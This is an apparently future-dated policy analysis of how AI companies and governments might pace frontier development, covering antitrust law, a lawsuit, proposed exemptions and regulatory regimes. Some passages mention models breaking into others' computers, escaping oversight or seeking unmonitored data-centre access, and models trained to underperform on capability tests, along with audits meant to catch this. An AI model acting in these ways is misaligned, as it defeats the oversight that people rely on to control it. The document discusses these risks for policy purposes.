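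During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. It launched its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, so the decision was less of a sacrifice than it had looked in September.

Anthropic's latest delay is different, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has moved technical staff to safety and security work and is setting up computing systems that better protect model weights. It has also suspended the general release of new frontier models. The delay came nine months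 after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and just after its newest model topped an independent ranking.

Amodei does not see this as a step towards quitting AI development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

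These pauses lasted weeks, and all but Anthropic's November delay followed an incident or worrying signs in a new model. In every case the company itself decided what to stop and when it was safe enough to resume.

### Whether rivals slowed down too

Companies rarely publish their training schedules, so there is little evidence of how rivals respond when one slows down. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work last summer, but each had an incident of its own to deal with, so we can't tell whether either was following the other's example. In November, while Anthropic was putting off pretraining, Google and OpenAI both launched new flagship models.

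Amar Ujala's count of new models is a rough measure of the pace. Releases by the four large American developers sped up after OpenAI's September pause, from about 0.8 a week earlier in the year to two a week in the six weeks to 18 November. But the count includes models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers had probably done much of the training months before. It doesn't show that the other companies raced ahead to exploit the pause, though it also gives no sign that the pause slowed them.

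Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that the industry needs to slow down together. In September he cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. On this view, companies already have enough reason to fix unsafe models, because customers won't want a product that ignores instructions or breaks into other people's computers. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this view. But the argument is weaker when outsiders suffer the damage, as Hugging Face did, or when a fault only becomes dangerous in a later, more capable model. In those cases, the company bears the full expense of a delay but only part of the harm the delay would prevent.

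Amodei, one of the industry's most prominent advocates of slowing down, recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, but his company, Anthropic, has adopted a 14-day wait. UNN attributes the gap to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement. The company calls the current wait an experiment, and Amodei says it may lengthen the wait over time.

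## When companies agree to slow down together

Anthropic would give up much less by lengthening its 14-day wait to the 60 or 90 days that Amodei recommends if OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did the same, because none of them would then fall behind the others. But agreements between competitors to produce less, or to produce it later, are highly suspect under American law.

### What competitors could agree on

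The mildest agreement is to share information about incidents, attacks and ways of preventing them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already do some of this through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are any start-ups. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

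Companies could also agree on common safety tests and standards while each decides for itself when to train and release its models. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a court to view joint investment in safety research, where each company sets its own timeline, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

Companies could go further by coordinating their releases. A recent executive order asks developers to give the US government a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models. A company that offered 90 days would reach the market 60 days later than rivals that offered 30, so it might want them to make the same offer. A company can also delay distillation by restricting a new model to trusted customers, but this achieves little if Chinese developers can copy a comparable model from another American company. Just Security points out that an agreement to solve either problem could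 look like a restraint on output.

The most ambitious agreement would limit development itself. Under Amodei's proposal, companies could limit the compute they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

Legal risk rises as the companies jointly settle more of what competition would otherwise decide. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares the three versions of *Coordinated Pausing*. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, this is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest version. Felstead also sees a dilemma, because the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties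 that make a pause work would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

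*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. By contrast, a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, called on every laboratory to pause for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused because, according to Felstead, none could be confident the others would follow. The 2026 signatories described the same problem from inside the laboratories, writing of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

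OpenAI responded with a company statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

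Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", was more specific. Holland & Knight set out its three steps.

The first is for companies to embed evaluators from organisations such as METR. These evaluators would check that staff follow safety procedures, report incidents as they happen, and independently assess how models behave. Amodei compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict their access or remove them. But each company can take this step without any agreement with competitors.

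In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, they might agree that once a model can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain rate, its developer must pass specified alignment checks before continuing. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". The third step would extend coordination to non-democratic governments and need international inspection.

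The plan's first step has the strongest support. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed agreement the same day, but general approval of the essay does not commit their companies to all of it. On common standards, Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent requirements, which differs from a limit the companies agree among themselves. In the statements the press reported, no company other than Anthropic explicitly supported a joint limit on pace or the third step.

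Little is known about private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Altman has said publicly that the companies can begin building confidence in one another's safety now. The reported statements contain no agreed limit on compute, no start date and no penalty for companies that don't comply.

### How American competition law treats a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains somebody, the Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first show an agreement, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals welcome the decision.

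If there was an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Judges assess most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, are illegal "per se", so the court condemns them without hearing the justification. A pact to stop developing and releasing models is, in form, a limit on output. Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument could save an agreement that a court had put in this category.

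Arguing that the agreement improves safety might not save it under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under this precedent, a court may count only benefits to competition, not lives saved. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient in AI cases, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product, but no company can be sure of that before a trial.

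Companies could try to defend an agreement to slow down under the doctrine of ancillary restraints. Courts judge a restriction under the rule of reason if it is subordinate to a genuine joint project between competitors and reasonably necessary for that project to work. For example, if three developers built a shared laboratory for testing dangerous models and agreed not to release a model while it was being tested there, they could argue that the tests would be pointless without the delay. The doctrine would probably not protect a general promise to train more slowly, because that promise doesn't support a joint project.

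The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government in time face only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The act therefore suits a joint programme of safety research. But it does not generally protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a slowdown would. Just Security adds that notification assumes a formal arrangement, so it rarely fits the quick, informal contacts between researchers that safety work often needs.

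A government waiver could take several forms, including published guidance or a review of a particular plan by the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law. A review often takes months. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. Companies could learn from new guidance what the agencies are likely to prosecute, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

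Only Congress can give companies firm protection against all of these, as it did for cybersecurity. In April 2014, the two agencies said that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and 20 months later the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gave them an antitrust exemption. That exemption does not cover the newer risks from AI models themselves.

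Legal risk can make companies less willing to slow down together. In the earlier stag hunt, where a shared order was worth 0.75, a company had to be about 59% confident that its rival would hold back. If mutual restraint also brings an expected legal cost of 0.1, the required confidence rises to about 77%. At a cost of 0.175, mutual restraint is worth no more than rushing alone, and no amount of confidence is enough. But winning the whole race is worth 1 on that scale, so these would be enormous sums. A realistic lawsuit would change the decision only for a company that was already close to indifferent, or one that gives next year's legal bills more weight than the long-term danger. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating, and a waiver would not remove either obstacle.

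### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this makes a subscription less valuable, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

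The plaintiffs cite as evidence the essay and the same-day public replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis. They also trace the coordination to the July letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They do not deny that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer says it "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements between companies govern safety. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. That should also help the employees, who addressed their letter to Washington.

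Harm is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. They filed so soon after the essay that a slowdown had hardly had time to make any subscription worse. November's run of flagship launches also makes slower progress harder to prove. Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining could give the plaintiffs some evidence, but they would have to connect it to an agreement.

Proving the agreement may also be difficult. If one chief executive publishes a proposal and three others praise it, they may have accepted an invitation to act together, or they may only have shared an opinion. The plaintiffs' case would look much stronger if all four companies adopted the same delay soon afterwards. Anthropic had already said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Such an offer could encourage other developers to slow down, but a plaintiff could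 present it as the first half of a bargain.

The case was a day old, and no judge had considered the claim, when CBS News (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*) and other outlets reported it. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since then. Even if the plaintiffs lose, companies have already learned that they can be sued over very little public agreement.

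### The Banks–Schiff exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed an exemption two months before the lawsuit, filing it on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill. On 23 July, they introduced a similar proposal as a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with sponsors from both parties in the House. The Just Security article is by people who helped to shape the bill and support it.

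The proposal applies to a list of security risks, including AI that helps someone make a biological or cyber weapon, AI that escapes its developer's oversight, AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Companies could in good faith share information about these risks and help each other address them.

The amendment covers coordinated delays as well as the sharing of threat reports. According to its text in the Congressional Record (2026) of 13 July, companies could exchange information to coordinate "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI. They would first have to notify the Attorney General in writing, describing the risk and the proposed restriction, but would not have to wait for approval.

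The bill includes several safeguards against abuse. In court, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for a listed purpose. It would also need internal controls to stop its staff from using what they learned for anything else. The Department of Justice could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse, even if the company meant well.

The amendment has two possible gaps. It expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts from the provision on sharing information, but does not mention the provision on delays in that rule. Companies could therefore use talks about a delay to form a cartel, although the requirement of an exclusive safety purpose should still rule this out. Read literally, the text also protects only the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, not the delay itself. Just Security interprets the bill as protecting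 coordinated delay more generally, but a careful lawyer would want Congress to state explicitly that the delay is lawful.

It is uncertain whether the year-end defence bill will include the exemption, so companies should not plan on having it yet. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, before further negotiations. In November, members of Congress were still pressing to add stricter controls on chip exports to the bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If neither the defence bill nor the separate bill carries the exemption into law before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

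Even if it passes, the exemption would only permit restraint. It would neither require companies to join a delay nor penalize those that left. In the earlier example, legal risk turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The exemption could remove that risk, but it could not resolve the dilemma for companies that would face one even without it.

### Safety cooperation or cartel

Amodei and Altman disagree less about a waiver than they seem to. Amodei wants the government to mediate between the companies or, failing that, to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a law to start showing that its work is safe. He is right about embedded evaluators and probably about common tests, but his argument doesn't show that the companies could lawfully agree on a training limit. However, a waiver from the enforcement agencies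 alone would not have prevented *Buist v. Anthropic*, because private customers brought that case.

Other people object to the coordination itself. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, sees it as a cartel. Trump himself rejected the industry's calls for regulation, so his administration seems unlikely to read the law sympathetically. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse", though they want a structure for safety talks. David Lawrence, another commentator on competition law, holds that preventing a catastrophe promotes competition. If that is right, safety could count in a company's favour under the rule of reason, because a disaster that destroys a market also ends competition in it. This argument is most persuasive for the worst risks and much weaker for an ordinary product fault, which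 is closer to the dangerous buildings in the engineers' case.

Antitrust specialists consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly wanted something between a ban and an exemption. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), their most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The Chamber published selected comments without counting votes, so the report doesn't establish how common each view is among specialists.

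A European case supports some of their suspicion. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission punished them for restricting technical development, not for fixing prices, and a pact to slow down AI would also restrict technical development.

But the carmakers had agreed to be less clean than they could be, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to be more careful. The precedent therefore counts most directly against an agreement that limits how careful developers can be, such as three developers agreeing that none would test its models more thoroughly than the others. It is a weaker argument against a minimum standard that any of them may exceed. The Commission also accepted that the carmakers could lawfully cooperate in some ways, such as working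 on quality standards for the fluid that cleans the exhaust.

The case also shows why a secret slowdown would be fragile. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. The United States has a leniency programme too, so every member of a secret pact would have a reason to report it before the others did. Companies that want to coordinate are safer doing it in public, with the government informed.

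### What can work without a state, and how a breach would come to light

Companies can make the first three agreements in the table under existing law if they are careful about what they discuss. The other two need at least a statute that permits them.

| Agreement | Without a state? | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of incidents and attacks | Yes, if companies leave out prices and product plans | A victim, employee or evaluator reveals an incident that the company concealed |
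| Common safety tests as a minimum | Yes, if each company sets its own timetable | An independent evaluator repeats the tests |
| Embedded evaluators at every company | Yes, as separate commitments | Evaluators report that they have lost access |
| Joint delay of releases | Legally risky | The model appears on the market |
| Joint limit on training or on AI's use in research | Very risky | Someone inside sees the computing records or the research |

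A broken promise about internal work is much harder for rivals to spot than one about releases, which they can see at once. Suppose several companies agree to wait 60 days before using a new model to improve its successor, and one of them starts on the first day. Outsiders may suspect nothing until its next model is unexpectedly good, and by then the company has gained the full 60 days. An embedded evaluator who notices within a week cuts the gain to seven days. To notice the breach, the evaluator needs to see how the company divides its compute and what its researchers are using, as well as the model's test results. The evaluator also needs permission to tell the other companies that a breach has occurred, without revealing trade secrets.

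Even imperfect detection could deter defection. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a shared order was worth 0.5, mutual restraint was worth 0.45 and rushing alone 0.5. If the rival notices in time and starts racing again, the defector gets only 0.25, the value of mutual rushing. Defecting is then worse than restraint if the chance of timely detection exceeds 20%, or 56% if the shared order is worth 0.4. These figures assume that the rival can return to full speed before the defector gains anything lasting, which becomes less realistic as AI speeds up research.

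Private companies have few ways to punish a company that breaks the agreement. American courts generally will not enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so if the agreement were unlawful, the companies could not enforce a penalty clause, and the clause could help a plaintiff suing them. The companies can expose the defector publicly or resume racing, but resuming the race also ends the restraint of those that kept their promise.

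None of this works on a company that never joined. Meta may stay out, given Zuckerberg's doubts about a common slowdown, and start-ups have the least to gain from a slowdown that preserves the leaders' positions. A voluntary agreement can work without such companies only while they are too far behind to catch up during the delay.

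## National rules that slow a country's own companies

A law can bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. If Congress made every American developer wait 60 days before using a new model in its research, Meta and the start-ups would have to wait, whatever they thought of the danger. The companies would also face less antitrust risk, because each would be obeying the law instead of following an agreement with its competitors.

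Carlsmith sees slowing a country's own AI companies as normal work for a state, since governments exist partly to solve coordination problems that private actors leave unsolved. Research on algorithms is the hardest part to police, but he is fairly optimistic about enforcing limits on it within one country. Governments already ban some research on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks a serious effort to enforce a ban is generally a strong deterrent. However, the rewards for secret AI research would be larger than for secret research on those weapons.

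### Approval before the next step

In Carlsmith's model of domestic regulation, AI companies continue to compete and keep their trade secrets. Before a company takes its next potentially dangerous step, such as a much larger training run, it submits a safety case to a regulator that has no AI project of its own. The company may proceed only if the regulator approves. The safety case may describe the company's most valuable methods, so the regulator needs neutral staff who won't leak them.

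The regulator decides whether a company may build a system but never controls the system. Carlsmith compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft without making any and doesn't require manufacturers to merge. He thinks AI developers should have to produce safety cases at least as detailed as those for commercial flight or nuclear power. Rival states would struggle to find inspectors whom both sides trust with developers' secrets, so this kind of regulation is much easier to apply inside one country.

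Regulators approve aircraft and nuclear reactors at different stages. An aircraft maker may build and test-fly prototypes before the regulator certifies the design. In the United States, a company needs a permit before it starts building a nuclear reactor and, under the traditional procedure, a separate licence before it runs it. AI is more like the reactor if a model can do damage from inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Certifying only the finished product would then be too late, so the regulator would have to give approval before training and again before internal use.

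Neither industry shows how to judge the safety of a model that can't be tested because it hasn't been trained yet. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of flights and accidents, but an AI developer's safety case has to rest on forecasts, tests of earlier models and plans for what to do if the forecasts are wrong. AI Futures Project mentions plans for handling a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and for catching a model that tries to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. The regulator would also need reason to believe that managers would follow these plans even when they were expensive.

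### Four ways to set the pace

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed four regimes for the US government to introduce, roughly in order of difficulty: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for certain uses, an age limit on the models that help with AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The government would choose either the compute shares or the age limit, not both. Under all four, auditors with extensive access inside the companies would provide the main check. These could be private organisations that the government certifies, or a public agency, though Congress might have to pass a law before an agency could compel audits.

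A temporary pause would stop companies from improving any frontier model, including internal ones. The government could order them to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any remainder idle. Auditors would check how each company used its chips and whether the outside customers were genuine. The group thinks the government could do this today with essentially no preparation. Companies could still stockpile data for later training and find more efficient ways to run models. A strict pause would also leave no compute for safety experiments, and an exemption for them would force auditors to decide what counts as safety research. The group therefore sees the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

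A government could let some development continue by requiring companies to spend minimum shares of their compute on other work. For example, a company might have to spend at least 70% on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Much research serves both safety and capability, and a company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does, so it could pass off capability research as safety research. To discourage this, AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results of the safety research and most of the code. A company that used the safety compute to make its models more capable would then pay for work that also benefited every competitor. But if the publication rules are too strict, researchers may avoid using the company's real production code, which would make their work less relevant. The group would begin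 with a safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions, and raise the share once the rules were working.

Companies could get around the shares by selling access to an outside firm that uses the model to generate training data and sends the data back. The group would ban companies from buying such data and from training on their customers' data. Even if every company complied, some safety research would still improve capabilities. The group assumes this would have the same effect as another 5% of compute, so the effective share for development would be about 10%. A fixed share also restricts a company less as it grows, because 5% is twice as much compute when the company doubles its chips.

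The government would therefore have to measure capabilities and adjust the shares. It could use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and keep some of the tests private. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests so that the government wouldn't tighten the shares. To detect this, auditors could give a model extra training on AI research tasks to bring out any hidden ability. They could also use AI systems to search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance. The group recommends starting with a pilot in which companies spend 5–20% of their compute on published safety research.

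Under an age limit, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. If a company trained a new frontier model every three months, its researchers would be using one about three generations old. The company could still sell its newest model in the meantime, so the public would get to know each model before the company used it to build others. The rule would also delay when an AI system becomes capable enough to sabotage research or give its successor its own aims.

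Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. A company could describe research as ordinary software work, or keep updating an old model and claim it was still the same one. The government would need time to refine its definitions, including exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, though the group would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. An age limit has a political advantage. It slows development most if AI greatly speeds up research, so people who doubt that AI will do that can accept the rule and expect little slowdown.

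A ceiling on assessed risk comes closest to what the regulator cares about. Embedded evaluators would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The regulator would average their estimates, keeping each evaluator's weight the same across companies. It would also have to define a takeover. The group leans towards defining it by early signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, because the government might no longer be able to intervene by the time a billion people had died.

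A company could meet such a ceiling by making its work safer as well as by slowing it down. For example, it might choose an architecture that is ten times less efficient but easier to control, or withdraw a misbehaving model from internal use. The compute shares add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, but the group wants to slow down most when models are strong. A ceiling could slow development most at that stage, because risk rises with capability.

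The ceiling is also the hardest of the four to prepare and to protect from pressure. Companies would try to convince assessors that their models were harmless, and they would have more reason to reduce next month's risk than to fund long-term research. METR has reviewed several companies' risks, but its reviews did not produce the numerical estimates that this regime needs. AI Futures Project thinks a well-run ceiling would be the best of its options, but a badly run one could displace simpler rules that are harder to cheat.

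The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but all support moderate trials now.

### What a ceiling of 1% a month allows

AI Futures Project illustrates the limits of national rules with a hypothetical case in which three companies have fully automated their coding. At full speed, they would take 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover along the way. The group supposes that safety cases could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The numbers are only an example.

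Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent takeover risk *r*, the probability of avoiding a takeover is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴. For a total risk of 40%, that probability must be 0.6, so *r* is 1 − 0.6^(1/54), or about 0.94%. The group rounds this to 1%. At full speed, the figure would be about 2.5%.

But 18 months is how long development would take without restraint. If a slowdown added a year, there would be 90 company-months, and each company could run a risk of only about 0.57% a month for the total risk to stay the same. The table shows how the ceiling changes with the duration and the number of companies.

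| Companies | Months | Monthly ceiling per company for a total risk of 40% | Total risk if every company runs at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 0.94% | 42% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.57% | 60% |
| 4 | 18 | 0.71% | 52% |
| 4 | 30 | 0.42% | 70% |

A monthly ceiling on each company's risk doesn't limit the total risk. Three companies could each stay within a 1% monthly ceiling for 30 months and still run a combined risk of 60%. The regulator would also need a risk budget for the whole period, and would have to lower everyone's ceiling whenever it licensed another company or the work took longer than planned. It could divide the budget unevenly over time. For instance, if each company stayed at 0.3% a month for the first nine of 18 months, each could run at about 1.6% a month for the other nine.

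AI Futures Project proposes a limit of 1% per month on the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control. It calls even 1% "enormously high", but says capabilities would be changing so fast that this limit might be very difficult to meet. The FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. The proposed limit allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and of a far worse outcome than a plane crash. A regulator that insisted on the aviation standard would have to refuse every license application.

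Nobody can measure such risks as precisely as these figures imply, since there are no past takeovers to learn from. How a regulator combines estimates could matter as much as where it sets the ceiling. Suppose two assessors put a company's risk at 1.4% a month, and a third, whom the company has won over, puts it at 0.1%. The unweighted average is just under the 1% ceiling, so the company may carry on. If the regulator used the median, which is 1.4%, the company would have to stop.

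### Whether the law could stop a training run

No law or voluntary accord in the table below requires a developer to get a safety case approved before training a frontier model. Of the bills, only the FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would clearly let the US government stop or delay a training run. House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, also called the Obernolte–Trahan bill.

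| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main powers or duties | Could it stop or delay a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Risk duties, fines, limits on sale in the EU | Only indirectly |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety plans, incident reports, fines | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports, fines | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | Rules in the same field as the California and New York laws | Probably not |
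| White House accord | Signed 29 September, voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors | Only if the company agrees |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force | Checks before public release | Not under the published rules, but the state could order it |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte–Trahan) | House bill, under revision | Audits, emergency orders | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar proposal | Not law; under negotiation in September | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | Unclear |
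| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Orders to slow or shut down systems after an incident | Mostly not |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Federal authorisation to develop advanced models | Yes |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But these powers concern models on the European market, and the act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches that market.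 A company that fears losing European customers might delay a training run, but the act gives less reason for delay to a company that wants a model only for its own research in California.

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents, and send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't refuse permission to train. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments brought it close to California's law. Neither version required developers to get approval before training a model.

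The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the fields these laws cover, which are transparency, outside audits and incident reports. These fields do not include licensing of training runs.

These state laws matter more while there is no federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts how the White House has tried to override them by executive order and other means short of legislation. The White House has also worked against new ones. In February, it told a leader of Utah's Senate that a proposed transparency law was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had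 passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. AI Futures Project thinks a state government could plausibly enforce some of the project's options alone. California would be the natural candidate, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there, though a company could try to move its training elsewhere.

The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and described it as "morally binding". The accord is not legally enforceable, so if a board ignored an auditor's warning about a training run, the government would have no power under the accord to intervene.

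China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. They don't apply to research that a company keeps to itself. Newer rules on human-like AI services, which the South China Morning Post reported would take effect in July, also apply to products. These rules therefore don't require a Chinese company to get approval before training a frontier model. But the published rules are a poor guide to what the Chinese state can do, because officials can put pressure on a company without a specific statute.

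### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call, described in June. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it as a separate bill in July. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on larger companies. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess how they handle catastrophic risk, including risk from internal models.

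The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development as well as its release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. One provisional and one final order could together delay a training run for up to four and a half months.

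The Secretary could use this power to stop training, but would have to show that the model was dangerous, whereas Carlsmith's regulator can refuse permission until the company has shown that its next step is safe. The difference matters most when nobody can show either, as with the biological risk from Anthropic's models, because a licensing rule would then hold the company back and the FRONTIER Act would let it continue. The act would also be the only legal basis for a federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, so other agencies could not use broader powers for that purpose.

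*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also bar large developers from developing a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing it is $10,000 a day. Other breaches would bring fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is less than half a percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised on the stock market in November. Defying an emergency order could lead to fines ten times as high and, for wilful violations, criminal charges, which would probably worry executives more.

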